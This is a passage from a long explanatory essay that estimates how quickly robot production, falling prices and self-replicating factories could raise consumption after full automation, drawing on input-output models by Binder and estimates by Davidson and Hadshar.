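| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws or ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

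Supplies of cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are far from limiting how many robots can be built. More dexterous hands would mean fewer robots could be built. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar designs, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more.

Suppliers can expand because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking. On current plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, after robots become really useful, they think production of 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Wartime industry has grown at comparable speeds. American fighter plane output grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second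 World War, up from 1.25-fold a year before it.

Building factories delays the start of production. A new one takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That is a small workforce for so many robots, so a shortage of workers should not limit production.

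Ten million robots is also few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If each robot did the work of three people, a year's output would replace 30 million workers, or 1.5 percent of two billion. So when the 15 years in the test forecast begin, the world might have robots for only a small part of the work that machines could do. These estimates leave out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production once there were enough of them.

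### AI that directs human workers

Until there are enough robots, AI could make manual workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before robot factories because it needs only cognitive ability. AI would tell each worker what to do next, use data from workers' phones or other sensors to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate large projects by adjusting plans as people worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time gain in physical output of about tenfold, rounded down from 12: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from more manual workers.

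Davidson and Hadshar base the first factor on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI could close that gap only where it comes from technique, but some of it comes from strength, stamina and years of practice, and a faster worker on an assembly line still has to wait for the line. It seems more cautious to assume that AI closes half the gap, which gives a factor of at most 1.5. Davidson and Hadshar point out that AI might also push people beyond today's best, which would raise the figure.

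The threefold gain from better-run firms is the largest and the least certain. It is based on top firms being about three times as productive as the average. But top firms also tend to have better machines and stronger brands, which good advice can't provide. They tend to hire the best workers too, so part of this gain may already be counted in the first factor. Still, human-level AI should be strongest at planning, so it seems reasonable to assume it could close half of this gap, for a factor of two.

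The third factor assumes that people who lose desk jobs take up manual work. If everyone in a cognitive job switches, the factor is 2 when half of all workers now have such jobs and 1.5 when a third do. These values could suit a rich country with many office workers, but the factor would be smaller where most people already do manual work.

All three factors leave out machines. Ten times as many good bakers cannot bake ten times as much bread in the same ovens. With the elasticity of 0.5 between capital and labour mentioned earlier, a labour share of 60 percent and no new machines, output changes by

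output multiple = F / (0.4 + 0.6/L)

where F is the gain from better-run firms, which is assumed to make machines more productive too, and L is the combined gain from better workers and more of them.

| | Davidson and Hadshar's figures | Cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product of the three | 12 | 4.5 |
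| **Output with no new machines** | **5.5** | **3** |

Running the existing machines for twice as many hours would raise the gain from 5.5-fold to about 8.6-fold, so a gain near tenfold is possible if all three factors hold and factories add night shifts. A three- to fivefold gain seems a better guess.

Even that would make the test forecast easier to meet, because the forecast compares consumption with today's and so counts gains made before full automation. If households were already consuming three times as much as today when full automation arrived, reaching 100 times today's level would take growth of about 26 percent a year for 15 years, compared with 36 percent if they started from today's level. If they were already consuming ten times as much, it would take 17 percent.

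## Work out how far prices would fall

A robot that works for $3.32 an hour costs a ninth as much as a person paid $30, but the things it makes would not become nine times cheaper, because their prices also cover machines, energy, materials, land and profit. Working out how far a price could fall means splitting it into those parts, then splitting each part again, because labour also went into the steel in a shelf and the press that bent it.

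### Adding up labour along a supply chain

McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, start from a simple rule: a good's price equals the cost of its inputs plus the cost of the labour that works on them. (They leave out profit margins.) Suppose making one unit takes l hours of labour at a wage of w, the firm spends a fraction a of its price on inputs from other firms, and those firms do the same. Then the price p is

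p = wl + ap = wl(1 + a + a² + …) = wl / (1 − a)

If every firm spends half its revenue on wages and half on inputs, a firm's own workers receive 50 cents of each dollar, its suppliers' workers 25 cents, their suppliers' workers 12.5 cents, and so on until wages account for the whole dollar. Costs that cannot fall add up in the same way. If every firm instead spends 50 cents of each dollar on wages, 40 cents on inputs and 10 cents on rent for land, wages across the whole chain add up to 83 cents and rent to 17 cents.

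McNerney and colleagues measured prices relative to wages in 35 industries in 40 countries from 1995 to 2009. On average, an industry's own improvements lowered its price by 1.06 percent a year, and cheaper inputs from suppliers lowered it by another 1.65 percent.

Samuels and Senel (2026), in *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, followed American households' spending through domestic supply chains. On average since 1997, 48 percent of the money went to labour, 34 percent to a category that combines land, buildings and most machines, 11 percent to imports, and 7 percent to computers, software, research and entertainment rights. If labour became free and nothing else changed, prices would fall by about half. They would fall further as machines and buildings became cheaper, because the method counts the labour used to make them as capital. Land would not get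 cheaper in this way, and the 34 percent figure does not show its share separately.

### The fixed-share test

Let f be the share of a product's cost that comes from inputs that do not get cheaper, counted along the whole chain. If everything else becomes k times cheaper,

new price / old price = f + (1 − f)/k

The price cannot fall below f times its old level, however large k becomes. A 100-fold fall therefore requires f to be below 1 percent and everything else to become more than 100 times cheaper. The table shows how many times cheaper the product becomes.

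| Share of cost that stays fixed | Rest 10 times cheaper | Rest 100 times cheaper | Rest free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The $3.32 robot gives a k of about nine, so it barely reaches the first column of results. But part of its cost is still wages, so k can keep rising once robots supervise, repair and build one another. Electricity at 10 cents an hour would limit k to about 300 unless electricity also became cheaper.

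The test assumes that production methods stay the same. If land is expensive, a firm can build upwards and use less of it, which lowers f.

### The price of a new house

The US National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) regularly asks builders what goes into the price of a typical new house. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports an average price of $665,298, of which construction made up 64.4 percent and the finished lot 13.7 percent. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) estimates that labour is about half of construction costs, and materials and components the other half.

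The table below combines the two sources, on the assumption that financing and profit stay at 14 percent of the other costs. It separates about $20,000 of permit, impact and utility fees from construction. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part of the price | Today | Site labour 10 times cheaper | All labour and materials 10 times cheaper | All labour and materials free |
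|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished lot | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Government fees | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Site labour | 204 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Materials and components | 204 | 204 | 20 | 0 |
| Office work, marketing and sales | 63 | 63 | 6 | 0 |
| Financing and profit | 83 | 57 | 23 | 16 |
| **Price** | **665** | **455** | **181** | **127** |
| **Times cheaper** | | **1.5** | **3.7** | **5.2** |

Robots on the building site would cut the price of the house by a little under a third. Even if all labour and materials were free, the house would still cost $127,000 because of the lot and the fees. A 100-fold fall would bring the total price, including the lot, to about $6,650.

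The assumed tenfold fall in the price of materials is generous. Potter points out that timber, drywall and concrete already come from efficient, high-volume factories and cost about as little per pound as anything people make. If materials fell only to a third of their current price, the house would cost $235,000 rather than $181,000.

Holding the lot's whole price fixed is too strict, though, because a finished lot includes streets, drains and levelled ground, which machines could also provide. If that work makes up half the lot's price, the limit rises from about fivefold to about ninefold.

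Land can also be a much larger share of the price than it is in this survey. Lots made up 26 percent of the price in the 2004 edition. In a city where land is half the price of a home, free construction would only halve the price. Where planning rules limit the number of homes, the saving might not reach buyers at all, because builders with lower costs can bid more for the few lots available.

Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and their average price was roughly $150,000 above the Census Bureau's, so the shares are probably a better guide than the dollar amounts.

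Regulation is another possible fixed cost. NAHB's *Home Building Regulatory Cost Burdens Increased 40% from 2021 to 2026* (2026) attributes $131,734, or 26.4 percent, of the price of an average new house to government rules. If that whole amount stayed fixed, the price could fall by at most a factor of 3.8. But NAHB represents builders, who gain from lighter rules, and more than $40,000 of its total comes from changes to building codes over ten years. Much of that money presumably pays for extra materials and work, which machine labour would make cheaper.

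### A shelf and an iPod

The price of a plain steel shelf could fall much further than that of the house, because its maker needs no patent or famous brand and machines can make nearly everything that goes into it. The main exceptions are the ore and the land under the mine, mill and factory. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in the US tables that Binder uses. If fixed inputs make up 1 percent of the shelf's cost, and the rest becomes 100 times cheaper, the shelf becomes 50 times cheaper. If the rest became cheaper still, the total fall could approach 100-fold.

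Most manufactured goods are less plain than this. Chen, Gouma and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the income to intangibles in goods production*, estimate that about 31 percent of what buyers worldwide paid for manufactured goods in 2014 went to patents, brands, designs and similar assets, and 18 percent went to machines, buildings and other physical capital. They calculate the 31 percent as what remains after paying for labour and physical capital, so it includes any profit from weak competition. They describe their results as indicative only.

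In one study, an Apple iPod that sold for $299 contained about $140 of parts and cost at most $4 to assemble. Free assembly would therefore have saved the buyer about 1 percent. Roughly half the price went to Apple and to the firms that distributed and sold the device. If that half had stayed fixed, free parts and assembly would have cut the price only by about half.

### Patents, monopolies and licences

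Lower costs reach buyers when sellers compete, but a patent or monopoly can keep much of the saving from them. Suppose no customer would pay more than $100 for a patented pump, and each dollar off the price brings in the same number of extra customers. If a pump costs $40 to make, the patent holder earns most by charging $70. If the cost falls to zero, the most profitable price is $50, only 29 percent lower.

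Patents usually last 20 years, so one granted just before full automation could outlast the 15-year test forecast. But it would protect only one design, and abundant machine researchers could look for others. Competition can also shrink profit margins quickly, as may already have happened in AI.

Laws that reserve work for people could matter more. In Lynch's survey, plumbing and wiring cost about $55,000 a house, without the fixtures. If half of that is labour, and the law still required licensed people to do it at today's pay, their $27,000 would limit the house to becoming 24 times cheaper, even if everything else were free. Potter reports that plumbers' unions have lobbied against plastic pipe, which is simpler and cheaper to install than copper, and that an elevator installers' union resists prefabrication. Rules also change slowly. Large timber beams took more than a decade to enter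 the model building code, and some states still use versions of the code from 2012 and 2015.

Cost differences between cities indicate roughly how much institutions can add to a price. New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, while Barcelona built similar tunnels for $243 million a mile. Both cities had access to better machines, so much of the tenfold gap must come from how each organises and regulates construction.

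### What happened when light and computing became cheap

Prices have fallen by orders of magnitude before. The economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light in the working time needed to buy it. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a candle gives in 77 hours. According to his figures, as reported by HumanProgress, that much light took 5.4 hours of work to buy in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall since 1800.

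Official statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), Nordhaus found that conventional indexes had overstated price growth since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, because they tracked the prices of candles and fuel instead of the price of light itself.

Most of the fall came from new methods. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes a tenfold fall between 1300 and 2000 to cheaper fuel and electricity, and a nearly 1,400-fold fall to more efficient lighting. Applying the fixed-share test to tallow candles would have suggested that light could never become very cheap, because tallow comes from cattle, which need pasture. Gas and electric lamps removed that limit. The test can therefore badly underestimate a fall when a different technology can provide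 the same service. It is more reliable for a house in a particular street, though taller buildings and faster transport would help lower prices there too.

When light became cheap, people used far more of it. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) found that by 2000 light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore rose at most about twofold. Incomes rose far more, so light must have taken a smaller share of them.

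*Understanding Economic Growth* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2014) cites a different estimate, by Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories, who calculated that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. The British figures do not fit that, but light is now a very small share of spending by either estimate. Another tenfold fall in its price would save a typical household less than 1 percent of its budget.

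The price of light also fell slowly. Nordhaus's figures imply that it halved about every 12 years, roughly a fifth of the pace the test forecast requires for consumption as a whole. Computing has become cheaper much faster. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, computing becomes about 180 times cheaper in 15 years. Samuels and Senel found that computer hardware accounted for between 1.6 and 2.8 percent of the value of American consumption from 1997 to 2023. At Davidson and Hadshar's pace, computing would have become about 8,000 times cheaper over that period, so buyers would have had to use thousands of times more of it for its share to stay so steady.

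### Cost disease

When some work becomes much more productive and other work does not, the price of the other work rises relative to the first. The economist William Baumol described this effect, called cost disease. A barber who takes as long to cut hair as barbers did in 1950 must still earn enough not to leave for a better-paid job, so haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions. Construction shows the same pattern. Potter cites estimates that output per hour rose only 1.1-fold in American construction between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6-fold in manufacturing.

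The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses cost disease to argue against explosive growth. When machines make some things cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs people, as it has from televisions to health care and child care. The essay's best example is coffee, which machines can already pour, though customers in Washington pay baristas $17.47 an hour to do it.

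A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose households always spend a share s of their money on services that only people can provide, and that the amount of those services per household stays the same. If everything else they consume rises 100-fold, real consumption rises by

100^(1 − s)

Real consumption would rise 63-fold if the share s were 10 percent, 40-fold if it were 20 percent, and only tenfold if it were 50 percent. With s at 20 percent, consumption of the other goods would have to rise 316-fold for the test forecast to come true. If s grew steadily from 20 to 80 percent as those goods became cheaper, real consumption would also rise only about tenfold.

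As in Trammell's string quartet example, cost disease could eliminate most of the measured growth without reducing the supply of goods. It is therefore a strong objection to the test forecast, which is about real consumption, but a weak one to a forecast of material plenty. Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive, but replies that services such as babysitting and singing don't hold back factories.

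Under full automation, the income from production could go to people who own machines and spend it on things that machines make. Production therefore need not lead to demand for human labour, although the essay also argues that it eventually must because it turns into incomes. The size of s matters more. Much of the money spent on health care and child care pays for records, cleaning, cooking and diagnosis, which machines could take over. The rest pays for what people insist on getting from another person, and nobody has a good estimate of how large that part is.

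### Why prices could rise first

All of these price falls depend on having enough machines, and Binder expects prices to rise first because machines will be scarce early on. Suppose a lathe earns its owner $20,000 a year with machinists working one shift a day. With robots it could run for three shifts and earn up to $60,000, before paying for the robots. Buyers would then pay up to three times as much for a lathe until manufacturers had made enough new ones.

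The same bidding would raise prices for households. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and Binder expects investors to draw some of the resources used for that consumption into robots, chips and automated factories. Construction workers would be especially scarce. If their pay doubled and builders kept the same margins, the house in the example would cost about $233,000 more, a rise of 35 percent. Owners would restart idle factories, and more people might work in manufacturing while the boom lasted.

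In Binder's model of this period, total output takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four. Shortages could persist after that, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If household consumption did not grow for the first four years after full automation, it would have to grow by 52 percent a year for the next 11 years to reach 100 times today's level, instead of 36 percent a year over the full 15.

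## Work out how fast machines that build machines could multiply

Growth of 36 or 52 percent a year is possible only if machines can make more machines quickly. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows rapidly once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. The speed would depend mainly on how much a machine produces in a year compared with what it costs to build.

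### Growth with a single product

Suppose an economy makes one product, a machine that can do any job, including building copies of itself. The stock of machines grows at the rate

g = sy − d

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, y is the yearly output of each dollar's worth of machines after paying for materials, and d is the share of the machines that wears out each year. If $100 of machines produces $80 a year, a tenth of them wears out and the owners reinvest everything, g is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. New machines start producing at once, so growth compounds within the year, and the stock doubles in 0.69/g years, here about one. If the owners consume half the output, g falls to 0.3 and doubling takes 2.3 years.

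Rich economies today have roughly $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, reinvest about a fifth of that output, and lose about 5 percent of their capital to wear each year. With these values, the formula gives growth of just under 2 percent a year.

Saving more would speed this up only for a while, because it adds machines but not workers. With the elasticity of 0.5 and the labour share of 60 percent used earlier, twice as many machines would raise output by 25 percent, ten times as many would raise it by 56 percent, and no number of machines would raise it by more than 67 percent. As machines pile up with too few people to run them, y falls until all the reinvestment goes on replacing worn-out machines.

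If robots can do the work, owners can add workers along with machines. Doubling both doubles output, so output per machine stays the same and growth continues. Trammell and Korinek reviewed several kinds of growth model and found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

### Two quick estimates for robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate how long robots would take to double their numbers, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI. Both gave about a year.

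One way to estimate how fast factories could double is to divide the value that US manufacturing adds in a year by the capital it uses. If this ratio, y, is about one, a year's output would pay for a second set of factories. The ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that factories rely on, which need a lot of capital for what they produce, so doubling would probably take longer than it suggests.

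The other estimate starts with the five-month payback on the $100,000 robot described earlier, then adjusts it for the tenfold rise in factory charges that such fast expansion would cause. If factory charges normally make up $10,000 of the robot's cost, the rise brings the cost to $190,000 and the payback to nine and a half months. If they normally make up $15,000, payback takes almost a year.

Davidson and Hadshar call these estimates tentative, and are confident only that the answer is closer to a year than to a month or a decade. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

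### A calculation for every industry

Both estimates treat one kind of factory as if it were the whole economy. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) repeats the calculation with every industry included, and since May 2026 it has used revised costs for robots and compute.

Binder's calculation starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 398 industries buy from one another, such as how many cents of steel go into a dollar of cars. Other official tables give the equipment and structures that each industry owns and how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures. Binder also counted the public roads, water systems and power networks that firms depend on, which raised the estimate of total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

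In the next step, each industry replaces its manual workers with robots and compute, and its other workers with compute alone. It buys both in proportion to what it now pays those workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing each dollar of yearly manual pay takes about 10 cents' worth of robot. Replacing each dollar of yearly pay, manual or not, takes about 5 cents' worth of data centre. Robots and compute become two extra industries, which have to buy their own parts, power and buildings. Binder estimated the robot industry's purchases by blending those of firms that make machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment.

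Finally, Binder set household consumption to zero and looked for the fastest growth at which every industry still gets what it needs:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of every industry, Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at the rate g. Suppose there is a single industry, where a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacement parts, and needs 70 cents of capital. Then 1 = 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.70g, and g is 0.64. With 400 industries, a computer finds the mix that allows the largest g. Economists call this largest g the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if all output is reinvested and production methods stay the same.

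If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, output would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of robots and compute lengthens this only to 1.2 years. If both cost ten times as much, doubling would take 2.1 years. The more expensive robot in the earlier cost table comes close to this case, since its purchase price per hour of human-equivalent work was 12 times that of the cheaper one. It could barely compete with a worker paid $30 an hour, yet an economy full of such robots could still double about every two years, because a fast-growing economy mostly has to build machinery, plants and power stations.

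The result is not specific to the United States. Using coarser tables for 18 rich countries and assuming free labour, Binder found doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data looked unreliable. The same tables gave 1.3 years for the United States.

### What slows the doubling

Each row of the table adds an obstacle to those in the rows above. The table gives doubling times in years, converted from Binder's growth rates. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy's doubling time to fall between those in the last two columns.

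| | Present hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and compute | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Minerals and energy need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and installation delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People also consume | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Delays hurt a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a factory that takes two years to come into use costs about 10 percent more in effect. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than quadrupled in those two years. For a single industry, Binder uses the formula

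g = ye^(−gL)

where L is the delay in years and wear is left out. The machines that start work today came from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by the factor e^(−gL). If y is 0.79, a half-year delay cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.59, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.37. With the two-year delay, machines that produced twice as much would raise growth only to 0.54. An economy that is waiting for buildings gains little from better equipment.

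Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average dollar is spent about halfway through construction, because the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. Binder therefore used an average delay between spending and use of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Even if structures took four years to build, the economy would double in about 1.4 years.

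Mining is a small part of the economy, so costlier metals would slow growth only slightly at first. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. Average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent now. In an economy ten times the present size it would contain about 0.15 percent, and each ton of copper would need about three times as much mining equipment. Much below that, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires must be thicker. Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in strong heat-resistant magnets, is harder to replace. Across all metals, Binder estimates that costlier ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

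These estimates stop at ten times today's economy, while the test forecast goes to 100 times. The world mines about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year and has identified more than 800 billion tonnes, which would last just over three years at 100 times the present rate. A hundredfold rise in consumption could come partly from better goods and from services that use little metal, and there is plenty of iron in poorer ores. But the mineral estimates assume the methods of 2017, so they can't be relied on for an economy 100 times the size of today's.

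### Energy

Oil would run short before any metal. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building a second economy of today's size would use most of the rest. Building five such economies would be impossible with present technology. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

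Electricity could replace these fuels at the cost of slower growth, because solar panels, batteries and reactors need more capital than oil wells and gas turbines. With full reinvestment and emergency running, before construction delays, Binder's doubling times are:

| Energy supply | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 1.2 |
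| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 1.5 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 1.9 |

Four hours of battery storage would not power a solar grid through the night, so the solar figures are too optimistic unless other power stations supply the rest.

In June 2026, in the fourth part of the series, Binder examined how much faster power systems could reproduce with better designs. The key quantity is energy payback time, the time a power system needs to generate as much energy as it took to build. On the 2017 tables, an electric grid supplied by solar farms takes about 1.6 years, longer than any other industry Binder lists. Today's panels are built to survive 25 years outdoors, but Binder designed a thin plastic film of solar cells that only has to last one year, with cheap iron batteries and power lines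 to match. Including the factories and their construction time, that system could double in ten days to a month.

That figure is an upper limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy could grow much more slowly. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, might well hold growth back more. The design also needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Still, the figure weakens the argument that clean energy must slow growth for long, though not the argument that land would run short. Binder's figures imply that covering all the world's land with such panels would supply about 330 times as much power as people use today, so a hundredfold rise in energy use would require covering about 30 percent of the land.

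### Methods designed for machines

Many of the costs in the 2017 tables exist only because people do the work. In the third part of the series, Binder removed the costs of offices, driver's cabs, staff lunches and payroll departments, which shortened the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. This is the best supported of Binder's four changes.

The other three are more speculative. AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so the machine's output by then would hardly matter. And with robots costing about 8 percent of a present wage, firms could go back to using more labour and fewer specialised machines. All four changes together give a doubling time of about six months.

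Estimates based on old production methods are similar. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less capital per ton of steel. If labour were free, US production methods from 1947 could support more than twice the growth rate that today's can. When Binder let a computer choose each product's method from those of five different years, and added three of the four changes, the doubling time fell to between four and five months. These comparisons are rough because goods have changed so much since 1947. Binder's overall estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months if everything is reinvested.

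The construction delays assumed in this part are questionable because they leave out all the time firms now spend on permits and other regulation, and they match the fastest building times anyone has achieved. Governments would have to agree to remove the regulatory delays, and record building times would have to become normal everywhere.

### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no real economy has. Construction would have to grow from 5 percent of output to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent. Binder modelled this shift year by year across 71 broad industries. In the model, a planner decides what to build next, and consumption never falls below today's level.

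Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them. Energy grows slowest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital, so Binder uses it to measure the economy's overall size. If half of output is reinvested and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. By then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries, and later doublings take about 20 months each.

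Reinvesting more than about 70 percent would not speed up the first doubling, because machinery makers cannot expand any faster. Turning offices and shops into factories would save a few months at most. In the slowest case, with 30 percent reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

### The test forecast, year by year

A hundredfold rise is 6.64 doublings. On Binder's figures, the time needed is

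4.3 + 2.3 + 4.64 × 1.7 = 14.5 years

That is just inside the test forecast's limit of 15 years, but it is the time for output to rise 100-fold. Households would consume only half of that output, compared with about four-fifths today, so output would have to rise 160-fold for consumption to rise 100-fold. That would take 15.6 years. The owners could switch to consuming more near the end, but factories that make excavators could not quickly change to making sofas.

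The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The case with a slower first doubling uses Binder's 6.7 years and generously leaves later doublings unchanged. The electric case assumes solar power with batteries at 2030 costs. That cuts the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.45 before construction delays, so each later doubling takes 2.6 years. The last case halves the later doubling times, in line with Binder's redesigned methods.

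| Case | First doubling | Second doubling | Each later doubling | Output reaches 100 times | Consumption reaches 100 times | Consumption after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's figures | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 14.5 years | 15.6 years | 77 times |
| Slower first doubling | 6.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 16.9 years | 18.0 years | 29 times |
| Electric economy | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 18.7 years | 20.4 years | 23 times |
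| Redesigned methods | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 10.5 years | 11.1 years | over 2,000 times |

A delay of 2.4 years at the start reduces final consumption by more than half, because it removes time from the end, when the economy is growing by the largest amounts. The last figure in the table is not a reliable prediction, because an economy thousands of times larger would run into limits of ore, land and heat that the model leaves out, and nobody knows what households would do with so much output.

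Cost disease would lengthen the wait. If households kept spending 20 percent of their money on services that only people can provide, the 316-fold rise calculated earlier for everything else would take about 18 and a half years on Binder's figures. The wait would be shorter if AI-directed workers had already tripled consumption before full automation, because the remaining 33-fold rise would take about 13 years.

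The test forecast is therefore plausible but uncertain. If production methods didn't improve and everything went to plan, households would come close to the forecast outcome. Better methods could make it easy to reach, while a slow start or an early end to fossil fuels would delay it by several years.

### Chips

A reader of the series objected that production of advanced chips could be the slowest part of the economy to double. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* supports this. The most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, and each weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million. Chipmaking also takes thousands of steps that interact in ways engineers do not fully understand, so even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers through the plant to find out why some chips fail.

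Binder, commenting under the name djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that firms can make up for long delivery times by ordering more. The later parts of the series support this for an economy that is already growing fast. Giving every industry its own construction delay, with extra time for commissioning chip plants, barely changed the growth rate. But Binder also conceded that one of the model's broader industries could mask a chip shortage, and had not studied this in detail. A shortage is most dangerous in the first few years, when one company's order book could matter a great deal and a delay does the most damage to the test forecast.

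The price of compute matters as much as the supply of chips. Binder's 5 cents of data centre per dollar of wages corresponds to AI that costs 54 cents an hour. Suppose human-level AI arrived at $30 an hour, which is enough to meet the definition. It would then need about $2.80 of data centre per dollar of wages. In the single-industry example, with wages at 30 cents per dollar of output and data centres that last three years, this adds 84 cents of capital and 28 cents a year of replacement:

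g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.28) / (0.70 + 0.84) = 0.11

If full automation were barely competitive on price, the economy would take more than six years to double, so automation at that price would not start an industrial explosion by itself. After a tenfold fall in the price of compute, doubling would take 1.3 years. That fall would take less than a year at the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured, but about four and a half years at the 40 percent a year in Zhu's index.

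### Planners and markets

The planner in the transition model knows the future and never builds the wrong thing, but real investors would have to guess. A machine-tool maker has to expand before its customers' orders arrive, and firms that lost money after an earlier boom might wait. The model also ignores permits, strikes, lawsuits and trade disputes. For the first doubling in particular, its 4.3 years looks closer to the fast end of the range than the middle.

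Markets might still reinvest enough, because the first doubling depends only weakly on how much people save, and returns would be far higher than any investors see today. Binder also points to rivalry. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Few governments would accept falling that far behind. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to expect high investment but not high consumption, since a country racing its rival would build more factories and weapons and fewer homes.

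### Possible and likely

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) objects that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables don't show when robots will be able to do every job in a steelworks, or whether some tasks will stay hard to automate for decades.

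Binder responds to part of this by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. In the interview, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder also repeats that competition would undermine attempts at restraint. Both arguments depend on what people and firms would do, so they are much less certain than the calculations about steel and electricity.

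Much of Grilo's objection doesn't apply to the test forecast, though, because its 15 years begin only once machines can do everything. Based on the calculations, it is reasonable to expect physical output to double every one to three years from then on, provided that governments permit the construction, owners reinvest about half of what they earn, and there is demand for what the factories make.

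## Look for the work that machines cannot do

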